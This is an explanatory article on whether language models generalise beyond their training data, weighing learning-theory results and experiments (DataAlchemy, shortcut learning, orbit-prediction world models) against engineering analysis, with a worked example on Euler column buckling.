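# Language models and systems outside their training data: the evidence and its bearing on engineering analysis

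## Recalling a pattern and modelling a system

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Engineers now ask these models questions about structures, plants and machines. A model may answer by *recall*, which means reproducing or lightly adapting a pattern from its training data, or it may work out how the particular system behaves. For a standard question about a standard system, both methods usually give the same answer. The answers can differ when the system is new, altered or failing, which is often when an engineer most needs an analysis. Researchers disagree about how far language models go beyond recall in such cases.

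### How a language model learns

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with a neural network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random, and runs it over a very large body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the network gives a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The error is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. In the text "the slender column failed by buckling", the error on "buckling" is 1 bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it one in a hundred. The average error over all tokens is the pretraining loss, which training reduces.

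This procedure does not distinguish between recall and a grasp of how things work. A model can lower the loss by memorising a sentence or by learning a rule that helps to predict many sentences, such as the relation between a column's length and its strength.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program makes the better-rated kinds of attempt more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills taught at this stage. The effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Many recent models also write out intermediate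 steps before a final answer, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links to better results in mathematics, coding and science. OpenAI's chief scientist still considers pretraining central, and his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other methods as mostly harnessing what the trained predictor already has. So the common remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" is a fair description of pretraining, but it does not settle what the finished system can do.

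### What the training data contain

A model's *training distribution* is the range of cases from which its training data were drawn, together with how often each case occurs. A case is *out of distribution* if it occurs rarely or never in that range. These terms are hard to apply to a commercial model because nobody outside the developer can list what its training data contain.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. For the sites OpenAI's own crawler visited, it lists only types, such as academic, patent and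 technical repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size band and is about as general.

Outside reviewers have found these public summaries of little use. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages were included. By December the Lab had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that lacked one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades from A+ to F, gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The best grades belong to openly developed models such as Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative.

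The gap matters for engineering because the data go well beyond the public web. OpenAI obtains private datasets from third parties, generates synthetic examples for domains where data are scarce, and pays experienced professionals to create material that represents real knowledge work. Anthropic's data include the prompts that it used in reinforcement learning. An examiner who writes a new question about a cooling circuit therefore cannot rule out that a contractor wrote a very similar one for training. A plant owner also cannot assume that the training data include anything like the plant, because much plant documentation is confidential and OpenAI's crawler is not designed to get past paywalls or passwords.

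### System models and world models

A *system model* is an account of a system's state, the rules that change it, and what an intervention would do. The vocabulary comes from control theory. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes the state as the set of variables that captures a system's condition without redundancy, and distinguishes it from the observations, which are what an outsider sees. In a water tank, the level and temperature are part of the state, and the level gauge reading is an observation. If the gauge sticks, the reading stops tracking the level, and anyone who treats the two as the same will misjudge the tank's condition.

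A system model can be in an engineer's head, on paper, or in the input to a *solver*, a conventional program that computes a system's behaviour from equations. A system model that a neural network holds internally, or builds while working on a task, is called a *world model*. The literature uses this term loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) takes its core meaning to be a prediction of the next state from the current state and an action, but warns that papers can report strong progress under one reading of the term and not be comparable under another. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have world models at all. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. The survey cites Yann LeCun's view that language models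 of the usual kind lack one in principle, and finds published evidence on both sides.

A system model need not be complete or exactly true. Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, point out that engineers use different models in early design and in operation, much as physicists switch between Newton's and Einstein's theories. A useful model must let its user predict what the system will do, work out correctly what an intervention would change, and know something about where the model stops applying. Prediction alone is not enough, as the example of a steel column shows.

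### A steel column

Press down on a slender ruler and it bows sideways long before the wood crushes. This is buckling. Leonhard Euler worked out in the 1740s when it happens, and Leon, a structural engineer at Virginia Tech, retraces the argument in a laboratory lesson. Take a straight column, free to rotate at both ends, and suppose that it has bent sideways by a small distance y. The load P then exerts a bending moment P·y. The column resists in proportion to its curvature, with a stiffness EI, where E is the elastic modulus of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Setting the two in balance gives a differential equation whose solution is a sine curve, and the smallest load that can hold a column of length L in that curve is π²EI/L². Dividing by the cross-section's area gives the buckling stress:

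σ = π²E / λ²

Here λ is the slenderness ratio, the column's effective length divided by its radius of gyration (a measure of how far the material lies from the section's axis). The formula does not include the material's strength.

Now take steel with E = 200 GPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently.

| Slenderness ratio | Euler's stress (MPa) | Compared with yield at 250 MPa |
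|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88 | well below: buckling governs |
| 100 | 197 | below, but close enough for imperfections to matter |
| 89 | 250 | equal: the idealised boundary |
| 75 | 351 | above: the steel yields first |
| 40 | 1,234 | almost five times yield: meaningless |

At a slenderness of 150, the formula gives a usable answer. At 40 it does not, even if the arithmetic is correct, because the steel would yield at about a fifth of the calculated stress. The mechanism of failure has changed, and the step in the derivation that makes resistance proportional to curvature holds only while the material stays elastic. Someone can find this limit by checking the derivation, but not from the final formula alone.

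The boundary at 89 is an idealisation. Real columns are slightly crooked, carry slightly off-centre loads and contain stresses left over from manufacture, so the change from buckling to yielding is gradual. In Leon's laboratory exercise, students compress aluminium bars between 8 and 72 inches long. The longer bars follow Euler's curve, and the shorter ones bend away from it towards the strength of the material. Design practice allows for this gradual change. The University of Michigan's teaching slides, *Analysis of Steel Columns*, switch formulas at a slenderness of 4.71 times the square root of E over the yield stress, which is about 133 for this steel. Any engineer would reject 1,234 MPa on sight, but the 197 MPa in the row for 100 is also too high and is more likely to mislead because it looks reasonable.

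Interventions show the difference more clearly. Suppose a brace is added to hold the midpoint of the column with slenderness 150. The effective length halves, the slenderness falls to 75, and Euler's formula gives four times the original buckling stress. But the column now yields before it buckles, which limits the stress to 250 MPa, so its strength less than triples. Suppose instead that the length stays the same and the column is made of a stronger steel, with a yield stress of 345 MPa. Its strength doesn't change, because stiffness governs at a slenderness of 150 and hardly varies between grades of steel. The stronger steel would help considerably at a slenderness of 40, where yielding governs. It also lowers the idealised boundary between yielding and buckling from a slenderness of 89 to about 76.

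The column example illustrates a change of mechanism, not a known failure of current language models. Textbooks and lecture slides cover the limits of Euler's formula thoroughly, so a model could get every row of the table right by recall.

### Ways of being out of distribution

A case can lie outside the training distribution because its *values* are new. A column might have a length and load that no training document mentions, but the same formula still applies. The model then only needs to have learned the formula and do the arithmetic correctly.

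New combinations of known parts require more than recalling a pattern. Texts on columns, steel in fires and corroded supports are common, but there may be none on a corroded column in a fire, in a frame that has already lost a neighbouring member. The answer in that case depends on how the parts act on each other. Heesch and colleagues note that the effect of one module on another is easy to analyse when the two connect directly and much harder when the effect passes through other modules.

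With a new *mechanism*, the rule itself changes. Yielding would be a new mechanism for a learner that had seen only slender columns. The example also shows that these categories overlap in practice. An analyst who sees only a new value, such as a slenderness of 40 instead of 150, may be facing a new mechanism.

How a learner extends limited data to such a place depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some extensions over others. Suppose the data cover only columns with a slenderness above 140. A curve that falls everywhere in inverse proportion to the square of slenderness fits them, and so does one that goes flat at 250 MPa below a slenderness of 89. No amount of further data from the slender range will distinguish between the two. A learner that prefers one simple formula will extend the curve up to 1,234 MPa, while one that already assumes materials have limited strength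 will not.

Engineers run into these problems more often than people in most other fields that use language models. They create new designs because the old ones are inadequate. When they modify a plant, it may still resemble its documentation except at one point, and the documentation, or the many similar plants in the training data, will suggest the answer for the unmodified plant. Engineers also have to consider *off-nominal conditions*, such as faults, unusual loads and rare combinations of events. They work hard to keep systems out of these states, so there are few records of them, and the worst may have none.

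### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers "88 MPa" for the column of slenderness 150. It could have reached that answer by recalling a worked example, by applying a recalled formula without understanding its limits, or by reasoning from elasticity and checking the result against yield. Asking for the working is of limited help, because Euler's derivation is also in the textbooks and a model can recall it too. The model may also not have computed the answer itself. Many models now work as *agents*, acting in repeated steps with tools and seeing the results, inside a *harness*, the software that decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. If the harness includes a solver, the solver may have produced the correct stress.

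Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that prediction alone does not imply that a model has the right structure, though realist philosophers take persistent success as a sign that it does. They recall that the best Earth-centred astronomy predicted the planets' motions to several significant figures, even though the planets orbit the Sun. Successful intervention is the usual sign that a model has captured causes. The same reasoning applies to an engineering model written by a language model. Its *conformance*, or agreement with the recorded behaviour of the real system, supports it within the recorded range but is little evidence of how it performs in states outside the record.

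A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because it may come from a misread question or an arithmetic slip. Competent engineers routinely recall formulas, so recall is not itself a fault. It becomes a problem when the system changes and the answer does not change with it, so the informative tests are those that vary the system.

Heesch and colleagues described production systems to a language model in random increments, then made small changes and checked after each one whether the model still predicted the overall behaviour. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.91 out of 1. It is unlikely to have memorised an invented sequence of changes, although the conveyors and robots involved were ordinary.

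Several other kinds of evidence bear on the question, each with limits. Learning theory can bound a model's error when the data change, under assumptions that a real model may not meet. Researchers who train a small network know what it has seen and can compare what it has learned with the true rules, such as the law of gravity behind a set of orbits, but their findings may not carry over to commercial models. With commercial models, experimenters can use a *counterfactual task*, a familiar problem with one or more rules changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. This exposes recall directly, though the changed problem still draws on familiar material. Tests in invented worlds go further by making the model discover the rules through acting, but these worlds are much simpler than a power station. A new proof or research result rules out plain copying, but mathematics has exact rules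 and dependable checks, which a plant with a sticking gauge lacks. Tests on engineering work itself, such as writing simulation models, finding hazards or diagnosing faults, come closest to the intended use, but they mostly score the output and so usually reveal the least about how the model arrived at it.

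## Learning theory and experiments on artificial tasks

The two curves that fit the slender columns equally well illustrate a general result in learning theory, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. It explains why the amount of training data alone does not determine how a language model will behave outside that data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with an example in which someone predicts each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is therefore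 wrong half the time, and a method that expects the past to continue does no better than one that expects the reverse.

This average treats every history as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because earlier days then carry no information about later ones. They still accept that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must have an inductive bias, and that weaker claim is enough here. Whether a model does well on a new system depends on how well its bias suits that system.

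Neural networks seem to have a useful general bias towards simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Almost all random data are as complex as they can be, but real datasets compress well, which means they are simpler. The researchers found that GPT-3, an early large language model, is biased towards number sequences that simple expressions generate. The bias is stronger in its larger versions, and even networks with random weights have it. This bias helps to explain why one kind of network can learn from so many fields.

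It is less reassuring outside the training distribution, a problem that Goldblum and colleagues explicitly treat as separate from their own. In the column example, a preference for the shorter rule leads a learner to leave out the yield limit. Researchers can use an *inductive bias probe*, described in the next section, to test which bias a trained network has acquired.

### A bound on error when the data change

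Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, revised in January 2026, apply learning theory to *chain-of-thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write before an answer. They argue that these steps imitate patterns from training and fail as the test cases move away from the training data. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

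R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·Δ + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- R_test is the model's expected loss on test cases, where loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is.
- R_train is its average loss on the n training examples.
- B is the largest loss that a single answer can have.
- Δ is the *total variation distance* between the training and test distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.
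- δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky training sample breaks the bound.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that B = 1. With 10,000 training examples and δ at 5%, the last term is about 0.012. If 30% of test cases are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the rest follow the training distribution, then Δ is 0.3 and the middle term is 0.6. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term reaches 1 and the bound gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

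The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The proof uses an inequality for quantities between −B and B, but a loss lies between 0 and B, where B·Δ is enough. In the example, the middle term then falls to 0.3, which corresponds to the model failing, at worst, on every case of the new kind. Even this tighter bound is uninformative when Δ is 1, that is, when every test case is of a kind absent from training.

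An upper bound also cannot prove that a model will fail. If the training columns all have a slenderness above 140 and the test columns all lie below 75, the distance between the datasets, Δ, is 1 for any learner. In the idealised version of the problem, a learner that extends Euler's curve below the slender range gets every test column wrong, while one that levels off at the yield stress gets every one right. The difference comes entirely from inductive bias.

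The proof in the paper's appendix has a more serious gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality applies to a function chosen before seeing the sample, but training chooses a function because it does well on the sample. For example, a model that has memorised its 10,000 training examples and answers everything else wrongly has a training loss of 0. If the test distribution is the same as the training distribution, Δ is also 0, and the formula gives an error of at most 0.012. But the true error is close to 1 if the domain is so large that cases rarely repeat.

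The usual remedy is to add a term for the complexity of what the model has learned. Goldblum and colleagues give a version in which the last term becomes √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned rule. If K is 1,000 bits, the 0.012 in the example rises to 0.19. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) derives a bound for multi-step reasoning that has both a complexity term and a term for changed data. So Zhao and colleagues are right in general that the guarantee weakens as the data change, but experiments are needed to show whether models actually fail.

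### DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues built an artificial environment, DataAlchemy, in which they control all the data a model receives. Its texts are short strings of letters, and two main operations transform them. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and shift moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with the instruction to rotate and then shift, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The operations appear only as the labels F1 and F2, with no explanation in words.

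The researchers trained models from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They also fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion), by continuing their training on DataAlchemy examples. The table gives the share of test cases in which both the written step and the answer were exactly right.

| Test case | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned |
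|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of operations seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair, both operations seen | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair with one unseen operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pair with only unseen operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models that had seen every pair of operations except shift-shift wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were copying the most similar path from training. Models trained only on rotate-then-shift and tested on shift-then-rotate always gave the correct answer but wrote a wrong intermediate string every time. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could apply them in the order it had learned and still be right. When the researchers repeated the swap with a reversal operation, for which order matters, the models scored zero on both steps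 and answers.

Changing the length reduced accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. The two fine-tuned models, trained on pairs of operations, scored 0% on single operations and at most 0.26% on sequences of three.

However, the model quickly learned to handle the unseen operations when the researchers included examples of them in further training. About 15 such examples in every 100,000 were generally enough. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. The result also fits a more favourable explanation, that the model already had most of what it needed and lacked only the meaning of a label.

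That explanation matters for the bottom two rows of the table. A model trained only on F1 cannot work out that F2 means "move the first letter to the end", and neither could a person. A score of 0% was unavoidable in those rows and is not evidence about reasoning. The relevant result is the one for new pairs of known operations.

### Why other experiments find the opposite

Two operations make only four ordered pairs, so a model trained on three of them has very little to generalise from. If the missing pair is shift-shift, every training example that begins with a shift continues with a rotation, so the simple rule "after a shift, rotate" fits all the data.

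In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of functions, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, and tested them on sequences absent from training. Networks that wrote out each step were nearly perfect when the researchers split the sequences randomly between training and testing. They got steadily worse as the functions' positions or neighbours in the test sequences differed more from those in training. DataAlchemy's missing pair is an extreme case of such a difference, because one combination of neighbours never occurs in training.

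Networks trained to give just the final answer did well only when the test sequence had the same overall effect as some training sequence, as rotate-shift and shift-rotate do. When Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps, these networks scored close to zero. A benchmark can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on how its designers split the data into training and test sets.

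Liang and colleagues used richer training data, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on chains of three operations chosen from five. With written steps, it solved 96% of five-step chains and 79% of nine-step chains, though no training chain had more than three steps. Without written steps, it solved 5% of nine-step chains. In another test, one of the operations appeared in training only by itself. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the operation. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that networks generalise on such tasks when their training includes the intermediate steps.

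Zhao's group and Liang's both fine-tuned Qwen3 models, and the written steps in both studies recorded the current string and the remaining operations. The clearest difference is variety, since Liang's five operations allow 125 three-step chains, while DataAlchemy used at most three training pairs. The operations also differ, which confounds the comparison, but variety probably explains much of the gap in results. DataAlchemy shows that models trained on a few rigid patterns reproduce those patterns, which is not enough to conclude that written reasoning in general is a mirage.

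### Goedecke's objections

Sean Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* raises other objections to the original paper. The paper's main model had about 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too few for reasoning to emerge. He also argues that rotating letters is computation and requires no choice between options, whereas a reasoning model tries an approach and switches to another if it is failing, usually in ordinary language. Finally, he objects that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

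The later version largely answers the point about size. Models with 3 billion parameters trained from scratch showed the same pattern as tiny ones, and so did the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. But fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples, on a handful of letter patterns. That much repetition may create the rigid habit that the test then detects. The result is therefore little evidence of what the same model would do without the fine-tuning if someone explained the two operations in words.

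The revision does not answer the objection about choice, because every step in DataAlchemy is still fixed in advance. Much engineering calculation consists of applying known operations in a new order, so a real inability to do this would matter, whether or not doing it counts as reasoning. DataAlchemy has no bearing on fault diagnosis, where an analyst must drop one explanation for another. The comparison with people matters less here, because an engineer who relies on an answer needs it to be right, even if a human expert might have made the same mistake.

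### Shortcuts and isolated subtasks

A model can also fail on new cases after training on varied data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a *shortcut* as a rule that agrees with the correct one on all the training data but has a shorter description. One of their examples is recognising strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training strings have at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two fits every training case and can be shorter than the general rule. If it is, a learner biased towards simplicity will choose the list and wrongly reject 000111.

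Yang and colleagues compare two ways of working through a problem with several parts. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model writes everything into one growing text and can read all of it at every step. A *recursive* model opens an empty context for each subtask, solves it there, and passes only the answer back. When test cases resemble the training cases, the choice makes little difference, because the ordinary model can imitate the recursive one with little overhead. In the experiments, the ordinary model caught up once it had enough data.

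The difference appears on new data, because the full text contains clues that have nothing to do with the subtask. For example, an intermediate value may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, so that copying it works. The paper's central theorem is that if a rule reads the full text, fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the subtask, then it must give a wrong answer on at least one subtask from the training data when that subtask appears alone. If it answered them all correctly, it would itself be a rule that fits the data by reading only the subtask, so it could not be shorter than the shortest of these.

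The experiments used nested arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. For example, doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1 gives 17, so the answer is 7. Both kinds of model trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and were almost always right on new traces within that length. On traces 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model scored 99.6% and the ordinary one 14.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%, partly because some individual subtasks were longer than any in training.

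Yang and colleagues tested what the ordinary model had learned by planting shortcuts in the training data that no longer worked in the test data. In the copying case, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and in 92.7% of test cases it gave exactly the answer that following the shortcut would produce. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcut, scored 87.3%. Five other kinds of shortcut gave similar results.

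Isolating a subtask rules out only shortcuts that depend on text outside it. The paper's guarantee covers subtasks the model has already seen, placed in new surroundings, but not new subtasks. A model that had learned to apply Euler's formula to every column would make the same mistake in a fresh context. The theorem also assumes that a subtask's description contains everything needed to solve it. In a plant, however, the right flow for a pump may depend on a valve two systems away. Many agent harnesses now give subtasks to separate model instances with their own contexts, which can hide the interaction that an engineer most needs to find.

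### Training data that produce step-by-step reasoning

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) ask what in the training data makes a model reason step by step. They predict that a model will do this when each token depends on only a short stretch of the text just before it, and will instead match the whole text to patterns it has seen when each token depends on a large amount of earlier text.

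Nadgir and colleagues model reasoning as a path through a network of links. If the last c tokens determine what may come next, each sequence of c tokens is a point, each permitted next token is a link to another point, and a complete piece of reasoning is a path. A model that has learned every link can follow paths it has never seen, and there can be far fewer links than paths. They prove that the expected number of random examples needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all paths is at most the number of links divided by ε. With 1,000 links, covering 95% of the paths takes at most 20,000 examples on average, however many paths there are. In their experiments, neural networks could reproduce more than 95% of the possible paths after training on as little as one path in 100 billion.

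Training text can gain this property if it states the current situation often. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", while others also included the new equation after each operation. The model that wrote the equation every time was right 97% of the time. The model that listed only operations scored 59%, hardly better than the 56% of a model that gave the answer with no working. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect. When they removed the record of the current string and remaining operations from the written steps, accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

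Writing out the state can make a model more vulnerable to errors. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which leaves the solution unchanged if the later steps allow for it. The model that wrote every equation did worse under this disruption, because an error in one equation carried over into the next. The model that wrote no equations reached the right answer more often, but up to 35% of its correct answers came with incorrect working, against at most 3% for the other model. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing out the state at moderate intervals. For an engineer who has to check an analysis, accurate working may matter more than resilience. But if the first written state came from a stuck gauge, the error could carry through the rest of the analysis in the same way, which would be dangerous.

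Larger models already appear to work partly in this way. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and a window of recent tokens that was less than 15% of the length of the full reasoning. Both models kept more than 75% of their accuracy on two mathematics tests and one test of graduate-level science.

On this account, calculation notes that record each intermediate load, temperature or pressure are good training material, and incident reports that jump from symptom to cause are poor. The structure also has to be visible in the text. When the researchers disguised the same network of links by relabelling tokens according to their position, the models needed more examples, in line with the larger number of links in the text. Every link also has to occur in training. A model can combine familiar steps into a long analysis of a plant that nobody has described, but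 it will lack a step it needs if the metal yields and the training data contain only buckling.

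## Models trained on planetary orbits and board games

DataAlchemy's designers made up its rules. Other researchers have trained networks on data from systems with well-known laws, such as planets in orbit, and then looked for those laws in what the networks had learned. They often compare this task to the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would appear, but Newton's law of gravity also worked for cannonballs and tides. An engineer analysing an altered plant likewise needs laws that apply beyond the cases already observed.

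### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The probe tests how a trained network generalizes from a small amount of new data. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the data alone cannot determine how the network generalizes, so its predictions beyond that data are evidence of the structure it has learned.

Their simplest system resembles a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The network trains on the calls and never receives the frog's position. The state is the pad the frog is on. Starting from the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

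1. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They label 100 sequences of calls according to the pad where each one ends, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. They record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. They start again from the original network with new random labels, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.

If the network has learned the pads, two sequences that end on the same pad should get the same label in every copy, and two that end on different pads should often get different labels. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that labeled every sequence 0 would satisfy the first property without distinguishing any of the pads.

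With five pads, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) always predicted a legal next call, but it scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. Scores were higher with fewer pads.

### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

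For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were accurate even 100 steps ahead, with a mean squared error roughly a thousand times smaller than if it had assumed the planet stayed where it was.

The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the rest of the orbit. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

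In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the gravitational force between a planet and its star. This force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The researchers then ran a *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions.

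| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a simple predictor that received the true state, and the search found Newton's law all five times. They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one population of solar systems, so a safer reading is that the network's force predictions follow no simple law, and the search returned whatever formula happened to fit each sample.

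### How changes in training produce Kepler's or Newton's model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to three choices in how Vafa's group set up the training.

One was the format of the coordinates, which Vafa's network received as tokens. There were 7,000 possible tokens for each coordinate, each covering about 2 million kilometres. The network represents a token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring positions are at first no more closely related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues tested how well the trained network had learned the map with a *linear readout* (usually called a linear probe), a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers with weights chosen to match a known quantity. The readout recovered 86% of the variance in position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances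 this poorly will have difficulty calculating a force that depends on them. More tokens also require more data. In smaller experiments with sine waves, the fitted trend implies that doubling the number of tokens takes about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map.

Using the coordinates as continuous numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then accumulate because the network generates an orbit by feeding each prediction back in as input. In the experiments, planets fell into the sun or flew off. Vafa's group had tried continuous coordinates and found them worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every data size they tried.

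The improved network had learned Kepler's approach. When it could use 100 past positions, readouts explained 99.8% of the variance in the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, but only about 90% of the variance in the forces. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the two most recent positions, the figures were 99.9% for the forces and about 90% for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

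r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t. The first two terms continue its motion in a straight line at constant speed, and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long arc of the orbit, so it must supply the acceleration itself to predict well.

These results show that a transformer can learn to compute gravitational forces without a built-in formula for gravity. However, Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of the law, which an engineer facing an unfamiliar system would not know. They also used the same central mass for every orbit, while in Vafa's data the star's mass varied between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's. A planet's velocity can be calculated from two positions, but the strength of the pull on it cannot, so with varying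 masses the network would need at least three positions.

The long-context network also predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks on accuracy would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. If something knocked the planet off course, a force-based network would need only the two newest positions to continue predicting, while an ellipse-based one would still be fitting points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the mechanism would do better in new situations, but describe this as speculation.

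### Effects of fine-tuning

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear readout to the unaltered network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the readout's force estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated with them at 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the internal signals for speed and distance from the sun but left the one for mass intact.

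Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass never varied. This explanation fits Vafa's test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but it does not account for the five formulas, because for those Vafa's group fine-tuned the network on 9,000 systems with different stars.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, a network that predicted poorly gave energy estimates with an average error of 140% through a readout but only 18% after fine-tuning, apparently because it learned the energy task during the test.

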